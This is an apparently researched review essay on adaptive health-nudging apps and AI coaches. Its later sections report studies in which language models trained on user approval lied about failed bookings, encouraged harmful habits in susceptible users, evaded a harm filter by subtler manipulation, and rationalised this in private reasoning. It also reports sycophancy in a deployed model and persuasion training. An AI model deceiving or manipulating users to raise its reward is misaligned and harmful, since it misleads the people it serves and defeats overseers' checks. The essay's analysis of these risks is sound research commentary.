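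In all, 1,522 people (11.3%) withdrew. The rate was 13.5% in the control group and 10.6% across the three groups that got messages. Lee and colleagues think people in the control group left because they had signed up for messages and got none. If so, one message a day was not enough to make large numbers of people quit, and withdrawal is an ambiguous measure of burden, since some people leave because they want more contact.

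Only 28% of the people in the analysis answered an exit survey about the nudges. Of those who answered, 78% of the learning group would recommend the nudges to friends or family, compared with 74% of the random group, 71% of the fixed-rule group and 49% of the control group. The control group had never received a nudge, so the answers must partly reflect goodwill toward the study. When asked how relevant and well customized the nudges were, 37% of the learning group gave a favourable answer, the highest share of the four groups.

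A survey of this kind can understate the share of users who feel pressured if those users are less likely to respond. Suppose 15% of an app's users feel pressured, and only 10% of them answer its exit survey, compared with 31% of other users. The overall response rate would be about 28%, as in PEARL, but people who feel pressured would make up only about 5% of respondents, about a third of their true share.

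In StayWell, the clearest refusals came from the 54 people who texted STOP, on average after 17 days. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues left them out of the later analysis. DIAMANTE required at least 28 days of step data, on the grounds that the algorithm needed that much to personalize its messages. The rule is sensible for testing whether personalization works on people who stay, but it excludes those who gave up in the first weeks.

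The same selection affects later analyses of the data. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* uses data from a year-long HeartSteps trial to study how engagement and walking influence each other. Its models cover ten participants, chosen partly because they had less than 40% of their data missing, a limit that would have excluded anyone who ignored the app for half the year.

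Simulations can have the same gap. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) describes simulated users for planning the next HeartSteps study. The researchers train the simulation on about 1,500 people who wore activity trackers for a national research programme, then refine it with data from earlier HeartSteps trials. If people who resent such apps leave few data behind, the simulated users will probably be more patient than real ones, and an algorithm that looks harmless in the simulation may wear real people out.

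### What users say about the messages

Interviews can explain reactions that step counts don't capture. In *Exploring the Acceptance of Just-in-Time Adaptive Lifestyle Support*, Hietbrink, Middelweerd and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight people with type 2 diabetes who had used a programme with fixed rules for two weeks. Once or twice a day, the programme asked short questions on topics such as mood, location, cravings and the weather, and replied with a text. If someone reported a low mood, for example, it sent a sympathetic text suggesting that a walk might help.

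Participants found the questions easy to answer, and several found the messages enjoyable and motivating. Others had trouble with the timing and frequency of the prompts or were less inclined to follow the advice. They felt that the questions reflected their situation only at one moment, so messages meant to be personal did not always fit. This suggests that asking people about their circumstances helps less if the system does not account for the context of their answers.

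These eight people were unlikely to resist. Their average age was 70, they were confident about exercise and diet, most had already begun to change their habits, and they had told the hospital they were willing to join further research. The interviews are therefore better evidence about bad timing than about unwillingness.

Younger people had stronger complaints in one small consultation. In *Toward Participatory Precision Health With Co-Designed Recommendations*, Guan, Amara and colleagues (2026) reviewed 61 adaptive programmes for people aged 10 to 25 and asked five young people to comment on the findings. The five said that constant notifications are frustrating and that people learn to ignore them. They wanted to choose which features to use and which data to share, and suggested quieter formats, such as a display on the phone that people can check when they like. Young people who co-wrote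 the review use the term "engagement paradox" to mean that prompts intended to keep people involved may drive them away.

The studies seldom tested this, since they rarely measured fatigue from notifications. Guan and colleagues found that few discussed ethics in any detail, and those that did mostly described practical arrangements, such as encrypting data or lending people a phone. None discussed whether participants could consent separately to the system using particular kinds of data in its decisions. Every study had at least one methodological weakness, although Guan and colleagues think that incomplete reporting explains many of the doubtful ratings. The published studies therefore give readers little basis for judging whether these programmes treated young people badly.

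Commercial apps use game-like rewards and penalties, such as badges and streaks, and some psychologists warn that these can do harm. In ABC News' *Nutrition apps can help build healthy habits* (2026), Courtney Simpson, who directs an eating disorders programme in Seattle, says some apps encourage calorie goals that are far too low for any adult. Game features then keep people coming back to a target they can't meet, and the resulting shame may contribute to binge eating. Isabella Anderberg, a psychologist at Flinders University in Australia, thinks people who already believe thinner is better are the most likely to misuse such apps. She also thinks the apps can be useful, for example in planning meals for people with diabetes.

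One user in the same article, Angela Drury, enjoys getting a badge for a streak of logged meals. But she said that when a notification told her she hadn't entered her lunch, "it felt like it was scolding me".

This evidence points to a plausible risk but does not measure how often it occurs. The concern is similar to Jacobs's example of Elisa, whose rising score could mean that her illness was getting worse. Simpson thinks that game features are not bad in themselves and that what matters is the behaviour they promote.

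### Whether the trials could have detected pressure

The table compares what each system could change with what it came to favour.

| Trial | What the system could change | What it came to favour | Evidence about burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | Theme and time | Ability messages, afternoons | Ratings, withdrawals, exit survey |
| DIAMANTE | Theme, time and silence | Fewer omitted messages | Engagement not assessed |
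| REINFORCE | Framing and other content | Less negative framing over time | Completion of follow-up |
| StayWell | Theme, time and silence | Little change on average | STOP texts, reply rates |

None of these trials shows a learning system drifting toward guilt, threats or deception. The system in DIAMANTE drifted toward more contact, which could have become pressure if the designers had allowed ten messages a day instead of two. In REINFORCE, the tone became milder.

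Mostly, though, the systems could not apply pressure. People had written or checked the messages in advance, and PEARL's algorithm could not have sent a second reminder or a guilt trip even if doing so would have increased its reward. MiWaves and Oralytics were similarly limited, because their algorithms did not choose the wording. The trials are good evidence that a learning system with a set of decent messages and a cap on how many it can send stays within those limits. They provide little evidence about how a system with wider options would behave.

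Most of the trials were also too small to detect a problem that affects only a minority of users. If one user in ten responded mainly to guilt, there would be about three such people among the 29 who got texts in REINFORCE, five or six among the 55 in DIAMANTE's learning group and 38 among the 378 in StayWell's. PEARL's learning group would have had about 200 in the analysis, enough to study, but none of PEARL's messages used guilt.

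The four trials don't report whether people felt pressured. Researchers could use the question from the sugar-reduction trial, which asked whether a message "tried to pressure me". They would have to ask it throughout the study and make a particular effort to reach people who stop responding, because an exit survey would miss anyone who had already left.

The papers mostly describe the messages a whole group received. They could also learn more from the data they have by comparing what the algorithm sent to people who had ignored their last several messages with what it sent to everyone else. If the first group got more messages, or more negative ones, Ghosh and colleagues' method of rerunning the algorithm on simulated users could help show whether the difference was more than chance. The REINFORCE team has put its data in a public archive, so others could try this now. With only 29 people,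 though, they would probably detect only a very large difference.

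## What changes when a language model writes the messages

The systems in these trials could send only messages that people had approved. A language model writes new text each time, so this limit disappears unless designers replace it.

### From a list of messages to a conversation

Suppose Ruth's app starts with a bandit and 12 approved messages. Anyone at the company can read the whole list in a few minutes.

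Now the company replaces the list with a language model. The app can mention the dry weather or her son's bedtime, but it can also send a sentence that nobody at the company has read. Because it rarely repeats a sentence, it can't learn how well each one works, the way a bandit does. The designers can let a bandit choose the type of message, such as planning help, and have the model write it. Or they can train the model on the results.

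The model can also answer objections. If Ruth types that she is tired and doesn't feel like going out, a bandit that learns only from step counts can't use the message. A language model can suggest five minutes instead of twenty, or offer to stop asking. Ruth can tell it whether she is busy, bored with the prompts or unwilling, which her step count doesn't show. But the app could also use each reason she gives to choose an argument against it.

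A system with a memory can use what Ruth told it weeks earlier, which can be more personal than anything in a persuasion profile built from step counts. If she mentions in week two that her father had a heart attack at 60, the app could bring it up in week six when she wants to stay in, or it could avoid the subject.

A language model can also try again immediately. PEARL sent one message a day, and HeartSteps had five decision points a day. In a chat, every reply from Ruth is another decision point, so a limit of one notification a day would still allow the model to make six arguments in ten minutes. A measure of burden like the HeartSteps dose would have to include those arguments too.

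### What generated messages have achieved

*Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared bandits and language models in the same app. Each day, the 54 active participants, mostly university students, answered a few questions about their mood, stress and confidence, briefly described their situation, and got one message about exercise. The message used one of four techniques: tracking one's activity, the benefits of exercise, the downsides of inactivity, or comparison with other people. For 28 days, the app chose at random which of five designs would produce the message, and participants rated how helpful it was from 1 to 5.

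| Design | What chose the technique | Source of the wording | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random template | Chance | Psychologists | 2.62 |
| Bandit with templates | Bandit | Psychologists | 2.76 |
| Bandit with language model | Bandit | Language model | 3.79 |
| Language model | Language model | Language model | 3.79 |
| Language model with history | Language model | Language model | 3.89 |

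Hofer and colleagues found that people rated generated messages about a point higher for helpfulness than templates, while adding a bandit to the language model made no measurable difference. But the templates were at a disadvantage because they ignored what people had just written. One participant complained, "I gave this whole message for like nothing." The result mainly shows that people who write about their day want a reply that takes it into account. It doesn't show that they exercised more, since the study measured helpfulness. Also, only 28 of the 93 people who enrolled completed the final questionnaire.

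When the language model could choose what to write about, it chose the benefits of exercise 60–70% of the time. The bandits have to explore, so they spread their choices more evenly. Their messages in this study were less gentle than the language model's because they included more warnings about inactivity, which participants rated lowest.

Some of the nine participants interviewed said they had told the app things they would not tell other people, including the death of a relative. One said this was easier because the app "is not an actual person". Another said, "I decide what to do with it", which suggests that a computer's advice can be easy to ignore. But users' openness also gives an app designed to persuade them far more information to use.

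*Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) did measure activity. It randomly assigned 54 adults, most of them not very active, to one of two versions of an exercise app for four weeks. Both versions had weekly plans, reminders and a picture of a garden that grew as people completed their plans. For 26 participants, a chatbot called Beebo also helped with the plans, answered questions and wrote the reminders. The other 28 had template reminders and no chatbot.

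Participants walked about 1,680 more steps a day than before the study. The chatbot group's estimated gain was 692 steps smaller than the control group's, but the standard error was 432, so the study can't show whether the chatbot helped or hindered. The chatbot group seemed to sustain its activity better from week to week, though chance could explain that too.

Attitudes shifted more clearly in the chatbot's favour. Belief that their activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points on a five-point scale among people with the chatbot and 0.8 in the control group, though the researchers did not test these answers for statistical significance. People with the chatbot also spent 5.6 times as long in the app as the control group. Under a reward based on engagement, like the one in MiWaves, that extra time would have counted as a clear success, even though there was no sign of extra walking.

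Beebo is GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, with detailed instructions. Before each reply it selects a technique from motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out people's own reasons for change. After each conversation it writes a summary to use in later ones. Separate prompts check every reply for five kinds of harm, including encouraging a user whose motivation comes from guilt or a lack of self-worth, and another prompt rewrites any reply that fails. In tests, the checks caught at least 96% of harmful replies. But none of the five categories covers continuing to ask after the user has said no, so a friendly reply that asks yet again could pass.

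The participants' comments suggest that the instructions mostly worked. "I didn't feel pressured. I felt encouraged," one said. Some wanted more of a push, and one felt Beebo was talking them out of exercising. Several spoke of the reminders as coming from Beebo, and many said chatting with it felt like talking to a person. People may therefore find such a coach harder to refuse than the anonymous app in Hofer and colleagues' study, and that difficulty would be a form of pressure even if every message were kind.

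The clearest evidence that generated messages change behaviour comes from a study of electricity use. In *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 233 students in Beijing dormitories to three groups. For five weeks, every student got a weekly report on their electricity and hot water use. One group got it as text, another as an image, and the third as an image with suggestions that a language model wrote for each student based on their profile, recent use and earlier comments.

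The group with suggestions cut its electricity use by 32.4%, compared with 14.1% for the text group and 16.0% for the image group. Both differences were statistically significant. For hot water, the savings were 14.1%, 4.3% and 11.5%, and the differences could be due to chance. The suggestions don't seem to have provoked much defiance. Of the students who got them, 6.5% kept using more electricity than before the trial, compared with 16.3% in the text group and 13.0% in the image group.

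Nobody in the trial got suggestions written by a person, so the trial can't show whether the generated wording mattered or whether any practical tip would have worked as well. The students also reported their own meter readings. The model was more constrained than Ruth's imagined coach, because it drew partly on a library of conservation advice and a researcher checked every suggestion before it went out. Checking every message is manageable with 78 students and one message a week, but not with a coach that replies within seconds.

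### Training a model to persuade

All three studies gave instructions to existing language models and did not adjust them based on whether people exercised more or saved electricity. When a model is trained to persuade, by contrast, it talks to a listener, a score measures how far it has persuaded the listener, and an algorithm changes the model to make replies like those in high-scoring conversations more likely. Training takes thousands of conversations, so another language model usually plays the listener. The trained model learns a general way of talking to people, which a company could then use with every customer.

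*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) bases its method on a theory by economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow about how much a speaker can gain by choosing what to reveal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a walk would do Ruth good on 30 evenings out of 100, and that on the other 70 her sore knee needs rest. Only the app can tell which evenings are good, and Ruth follows its recommendations as long as they are right at least half the time. If the app recommends a walk only on the 30 good evenings, she goes out 30 times. If it also recommends one on 30 of the bad evenings, half of its 60 recommendations are still right, so she follows them all and walks twice as often, even if she knows how the app chooses.

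In the experiments, the listener was Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, which rated its position on debating topics from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The reward was the change in that position, regardless of whether the arguments were accurate. Over three rounds of argument, a smaller model shifted the listener's position by an average of 0.21 points before training and 0.38 points after. The trained model also did better with two listeners not used in its training, though only slightly with one of them.

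Having more rounds made a much bigger difference. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model without such training, moved the simulated listener by 0.23 points in one round and by 1.27 in three. Cheng and You asked 45 people to review transcripts, and the reviewers' judgements suggest that the listener changed its position in reasonable ways. But the reviewers were not being persuaded themselves, so this is only indirect evidence about how people would respond.

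A system from January 2026 also estimates the listener's personality. Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, trained it to ask for donations to a children's charity. After every exchange, it uses the latest lines to estimate 81 numbers that describe the listener's personality and values. It then chooses one of 27 strategies, such as an appeal to the charity's credibility, and usually retrieves a suitable line from a collection of 1,017 conversations between people. It is therefore partway between a bandit with a list and a model that writes freely. Its reward has three parts:

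reward = 0.4 × agreement + 0.4 × donation − 0.2 × change of mind

A Mistral language model played the donor. Zeng and colleagues report their gains only in graphs, which show that the system generally earned more reward when it used the personality estimates, and that the penalty reduced changes of mind while slightly increasing donations. But these rewards are predicted, and the predictors did poorly when tested on the human conversations, explaining about 1% of the variation in agreement and about 15% in donations. In a published sample conversation, the simulated donor is asked how much it would give and responds as if it were the fundraiser, asking whether $2 would "feel comfortable for you today".

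This is weak evidence that the system would persuade people, but it shows what designers are now trying to build. Kaptein and Eckles needed repeated observations to estimate how a person responds to different kinds of influence, whereas Zeng and colleagues' system is designed to infer from a few lines of chat how to approach a stranger.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system with the largest reported gain, which dates from October 2026. The system rewards a model for each shift in a simulated listener's belief as well as for the final decision. Qwen3-14B plays the listener, who has a hidden reason to resist: a firm belief, a threat to their identity, a dislike of pressure or mixed feelings. Qwen3-14B is instructed to resist more if the persuader is pushy or repetitive.

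After each exchange, the researchers make a copy of the conversation and put three yes-or-no questions to the listener there. They ask whether the persuader understands its worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether it has become more open to the proposal. For each question, they subtract the probability that the listener would answer "no" from the probability that it would answer "yes". The average of the three results is the belief score B, which runs from −1 to 1. The reward for a turn is half the change in that score:

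reward for turn t = (B(t) − B(t−1)) / 2

For example, a reply that moves B from −0.4 to 0.2 earns 0.3. At the end, the model gets 3 points if the listener accepts, 1 if the listener accepts on a condition, −1 if the listener is undecided and −3 if the listener refuses. A second language model adds or subtracts up to 2 points based on the quality of the strategy.

The rewards for single turns help because final scores often contain little information. If four practice conversations all end undecided, only the belief scores show which came closest to success. In 120 test scenarios about health, money, work, education and relationships, the trained model won full acceptance 52.5% of the time, compared with 35.8% for the same model trained without the belief rewards and 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the models without this training.

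Most of the gain came from listeners who would otherwise have remained undecided. The undecided share fell from 39.2% without the belief rewards to 17.5% with them, while refusals stayed at about the same level as with the other systems. "Undecided" included listeners who needed time to think, and the model lost a point if it left them undecided. If Ruth told a coach trained like this that she would sleep on it, the conversation would count as a failure. If she refused because the proposal conflicted with her values, the coach would be penalized as much as for any other refusal.

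The model's learned approach looks more like good coaching than bullying. About 80% of its opening messages contained a question about the listener's concerns, and it moved on to practical plans and requests for a commitment later. The listener was programmed to dislike pressure, which probably helped the model learn this approach. But with a listener that gave in to guilt, the model could learn to use guilt, because none of the three questions asks whether the listener feels pressured. Liu and colleagues point out that designers could add such a question and subtract its score from the reward, but they didn't do so in their experiments.

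### When changing one's mind lowers the score

The penalty in Zeng and colleagues' reward makes sense for fundraising, because some people in the human conversations agreed to donate and then gave nothing. In a health coach, the same penalty would mean something different, since a user who changes her mind may be withdrawing her consent.

In an invented example, suppose Ruth's app asks her to take up evening walks. The app uses the same weights, with an evening walk in place of the donation, and each part of the reward is either 0 or 1.

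| What Ruth does | Score |
|---|---|
| Refuses from the start | 0 |
| Agrees, then withdraws before walking | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Agrees and walks | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |

If Ruth agrees and then withdraws, the app loses 0.6 points. It could prevent this by making sure she means it, perhaps by asking whether evenings suit her. It could also remind her that she promised, make her feel fickle, or not mention that she can stop. As long as she walks, the app gets the same score in each case.

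The app also scores higher when she agrees and later withdraws than when she honestly refuses, so it gains by talking her into something she doesn't want. A penalty above 0.4 for withdrawn agreements would remove that incentive, but it would strengthen the app's incentive to stop her from withdrawing.

This reward conflicts with Jacobs's condition that users must be able to withdraw consent easily at any time. To meet that condition, designers would have to distinguish a missed plan from a withdrawal of consent. A language model can often distinguish "my son is ill tonight" from "please stop asking me", which a step counter can't. The designers could then exempt requests to stop from the penalty and have the coach stop trying to persuade the user.

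### Coaches already on the market

A commercial coach may be an existing model with instructions, like Beebo, or its maker may also train it on user outcomes, such as how much people walk or whether they keep subscribing. A coach that is only prompted can still be pushy because of its instructions or its earlier training, which usually includes people's ratings of its answers. But it doesn't learn to push more when pushing gets other users to walk.

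The distinction is not perfectly sharp. In Hofer and colleagues' study, the version with a history had access to its earlier messages and their ratings, so it could adapt to a user without further training. A company can also test two sets of instructions and keep whichever gets people to walk more, so user outcomes shape what the model writes even though the model itself stays the same.

There is no clear evidence that any of the coaches described here is trained on user outcomes. Google Research's *How we are building the personal health coach* explains that Google's coach for Fitbit users is built on its Gemini models. That doesn't show whether Google also trains the coach on what users do after receiving its advice. Android Authority's *Google Health Coach is officially here to replace generic fitness advice* (2026) reports that the coach left its public preview in May, with adaptive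 fitness plans for paying subscribers.

Complaints soon followed. A reviewer at Android Authority who had been sleeping badly found the coach's repeated advice to rest endearing at first, then compared it to a "nagging voice". In June, *‘The coach suggested I ditch my dog’* (Blake, 2026) reported that users were getting "unhinged" fitness advice. TechRadar's *‘Nonstop lies from the AI’* covers complaints that the app invented workouts, which is a problem of accuracy rather than pressure. At the end of November, *Here's Why The Fitbit Air's AI Coach Is The Feature Users Dislike* (Stinson, 2026) reported that even devoted users seemed put off by the coach.

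These product reports don't show that the coach has learned to pressure people, and reviews and social media posts can't show how many users share a complaint. A simpler explanation for the nagging is that if someone sleeps badly every night, a model that reads their sleep data may give the same advice every day. Some of Beebo's users also found its messages repetitive, although its instructions called for variety and included its last ten notifications. Repetition can therefore feel like pressure even when the system isn't learning from a reward. A system that did learn from users' reactions might even have dropped the advice once the reviewer started ignoring it.

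Bhatia (2026) says in *I've used Google Health for 2 months. Here's what I love* that the coach remembers too much and gives users too little control over their data. Google has promised not to use Fitbit users' health data for its advertising business. That promise would stop Google Ads from using what Ruth said about her father to sell her something, but it doesn't limit how the coach could use the same information to get her to exercise.

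TechRadar's *It 'inanely comments on things you've already done'* reports that an update lets users hide Google's AI coach, and Persaud (2026), in *Don't like Google Health's AI Coach?*, explains how to turn it off. The number of people who turn it off would be a better measure of burden than the number who complain online. But if Google ever trained the coach to keep that number down, turning it off would be another change of mind that the system was trained to prevent.

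## Whether rewarding user response produces manipulation

A company that trains a coach on users' responses could make it manipulative without meaning to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration with simulated users. The researchers further trained a small language model that already had safety training, this time to win users' approval. After this, it encouraged some users to steal, lied about failed bookings and left out the risks of harmful habits.

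The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in rounds. In each round, the model replied to a batch of simulated users, played by another language model that rated the replies from 1 to 10. The program treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. It then adjusted the model accordingly, without rewarding manipulation as such. Each new round started from the adjusted model, and training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

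### What the model learned in four settings

In the therapy setting, users described a problem such as gambling, drinking or violent anger, wanted to hear that they could give in to it, and rated the model highly when it agreed. Within a few rounds the model began to encourage them, and it became more extreme with more training. One simulated pharmacist was thinking of taking medicine from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

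In the booking setting, users wanted a flight, a hotel, a restaurant table or event tickets, but the booking tool always returned an error they couldn't see. Users tended to give low ratings when the model reported the error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened, or to make the user doubt whether to book at all. In the political setting, the model already tended to agree with users, and after training it endorsed even extreme views.

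The advice setting is the closest to a health coach, because the reward depended partly on what users did after reading a reply. The simulated users were unsure about doing something risky. One asked whether online bingo was a safe way to relax or might lead to worse gambling, and others asked about smoking, drinking or neglecting their medication. After the model gave its advice, a second language model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead. The program then randomly decided whether they did, based on that probability, and the conversation continued from there. Williams and colleagues designed the simulation so that users who did the harmful thing had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings.

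The model could therefore get more approval by making the harmful choice more likely. It learned to leave out the negative consequences, and simulated users made that choice much more often than before training. Such a reply is manipulative even if every sentence in it is true, because someone who asks about risks and hears only about benefits comes away with a false picture.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the link between harmful actions and higher ratings is unrealistic. The model also gave some problematic advice in this setting before the extra training, so the training had to change its behavior less. The users' actions were random draws based on another model's guess, so the result can't be used to estimate how often real people would follow such advice.

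### Why two users in a hundred were enough

So far, every simulated user was gameable, meaning harmful replies could get them to give a positive signal. Williams and colleagues thought this was least realistic in the therapy setting, because many real people would rather hear a difficult truth, so they mixed gameable users with others who rewarded good advice. The model could read a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as easily led and the others as independent.

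Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. A made-up example with ratings out of 10 shows why such a small group can matter.

| Policy | Gameable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 4 | 8 | 7.92 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
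| Encouragement for gameable users only | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Encouraging everyone would lower ratings sharply, so training steers the model away from it. Encouraging only the gameable users gets the highest ratings of the three policies, for the same reason that personalization favoured the guilt message in the earlier example. It raises the average rating by only 0.1 points, which a developer watching the average would hardly notice.

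The model needs some way to recognize these users, but the clue can be trivial. In one variant, gameable users had red as their favourite colour and the others had blue, and the model learned to use this difference. In another, the opening messages were identical and the only clues came from the rest of the conversation. There the model made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. Half of the users in these variants were gameable, so encouraging a user of unknown type was more likely to be rewarded than it would be if only 2% were. With the ratings in the table, encouraging a user raises the model's expected rating only if the user is more than 55% likely to be gameable.

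Ruth's app would have better clues than a favourite colour, such as how many prompts she has ignored and what she has told it about her father.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the change. Williams and colleagues gave their trained models two tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and one for toxic language. Scores often barely moved, even for models trained on gameable users alone. For the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users, scores were no different from before training. This makes sense if the model behaves badly only in response to certain cues, which a general test is unlikely to contain. To find the problem, a developer would have to examine replies to users like those in the training data, which outsiders usually can't do.

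### Remedies that did not work

Williams and colleagues found the harmful behaviour harder to reduce than they had expected. They first added training examples from two public collections of human judgements about safe and helpful replies. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The examples did improve the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those scores could conclude that the remedy had worked.

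The other remedy was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful before they could influence the training. The researchers tried judging harm with a general question, a list of principles, and a five-point scale. In another version, they used the harmful conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every setting.

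In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings. The model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. This protected its rating just as well, and the filter was less likely to flag it. Users were also less likely to catch it, since they would discover a false confirmation at the airport but might never recognize the question about the weather as manipulation.

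In the therapy and political settings, the filter detected most of the harmful replies, but the model still became consistently harmful by learning from the borderline ones that the filter missed. In the booking and advice settings, the filter often failed to detect the harm. A filter on Ruth's coach might well catch "You're letting your son down" but miss a friendly question about whether she still wants to be the person who signed up.

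Williams and colleagues also gave the therapy model a private space to write out its reasoning before replying. In almost every case, it justified the harmful reply as good for the user, sometimes while planning to deceive them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", after the human habit of finding justifications for what one already wants to do. The model had not written out its reasoning during training, so the approval reward had not directly shaped these justifications.

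A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produced the reply, so these passages don't prove that it intended to manipulate anyone. But they suggest that reading a coach's reasoning is a weak check for manipulation. If a coach trained to increase step counts wrote that Ruth always feels better after a walk and so needs a reminder of her promise, a reviewer might see only concern for her health.

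### How far the result carries over to real people

The most obvious objection is that the researchers instructed the simulated users to reward bad replies. Williams and colleagues answer that only a small share of real users would have to do the same. They cite work by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead their raters. There is now also evidence from deployed systems.

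In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

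OpenAI changed several things at once, so it's impossible to tell from this episode how much the new reward contributed. OpenAI also doesn't report that the model singled out susceptible users. But the update passed the company's tests before reaching the public, much as one would expect from the benchmark results.

Real users also sometimes approve of replies that may harm their judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead to actions that don't fit the user's values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The problem was more frequent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about healthcare and wellness.

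In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts what people will prefer and can serve as a reward in training. Although developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes scored the more harmful reply higher. These findings make Williams and colleagues' gameable users more plausible, but they don't show that the ratings caused the behaviour. Many of the users had also asked Claude to decide for them, so their approval may partly reflect a wish to defer.

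Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted. But most users who had acted on a distorted belief still held it, which is another reason not to treat a lack of regret as evidence that an influence was harmless.

A second objection is that the models tested were small. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, over three times as many as the Llama model, but that is still small by today's standards. A more capable model might resist the drift toward manipulation because of better safety training, or it might be better at recognizing which users are susceptible. These experiments don't show which effect would be stronger. The training method is still in use. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (October 2026) described small assistants trained to maximize the average rating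 from simulated users. They scored higher than assistants rewarded by a separate judge on a checklist of what a good answer should contain, but such a checklist is not designed to detect manipulation.

The model also gave only one or two replies per conversation. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten, the training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much further. They expect better training methods to make long-run manipulation more effective, which is plausible but still a prediction. *MIMESIS* (2026), a paper on building simulated users for this kind of training, cites their work and warns that a higher reward does not guarantee that users benefit, particularly in persuasion tasks.

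The main difference between these experiments and a health coach is that the models were rewarded for approval. A coach trained on thumbs up would probably tell Ruth that she deserves an evening on the sofa, but one trained on her steps would have no reason to, and if its behavior drifted, it would be toward whatever gets her out of the house. The experiments therefore support the general claim that training can teach a model harmful ways to increase its reward, including ways that work only on a few people, but they don't show that guilt or false urgency would raise a step count.

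### Training for sales, votes and attention

Other rewards can have similar effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of each version. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

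The table shows the share of messages that another model, GPT-4o, flagged as harmful before and after training with text feedback.

| Type of harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist language in election messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
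| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harm increased in nine of the ten pairs, but most of the increases were small. El and Zou emphasize relative changes, which look larger than the absolute ones. Their summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%.

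The reward may not explain every increase in misrepresentation. With the simpler method, the share of Qwen's pitches containing misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but its pitches barely won more often. If customers weren't rewarding the false claims, further training itself may have made the model less accurate. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would help distinguish the two explanations.

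El and Zou tested one result on people. In 925 comparisons, participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions 56.2% of the time, so the gain in appeal carried over from simulated customers to real people. The test didn't establish whether false claims made the descriptions more appealing. However, the study does show that harm can increase even when the simulated audience isn't designed to reward it. El and Zou gave their simulated people ordinary personas, whereas Williams and colleagues instructed theirs to reward harmful replies.

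### When the instructions ask for manipulation

Much of the evidence that AI can manipulate people comes from studies in which researchers told models to do it. These studies help to show which tactics work on people, and so which ones a model might learn if it were rewarded for getting users to respond. They can't show whether a model rewarded this way would learn to manipulate.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed hypothetical decisions with GPT-4o. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss drug, and others chose how to respond to an emotional problem, such as criticism at work. In each case one option was good and three were harmful. A neutral version of the assistant tried to help. A manipulative version had instructions to steer people toward a particular harmful option, with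 a promise of 100 points for success. The points existed only in the instructions, and no training took place.

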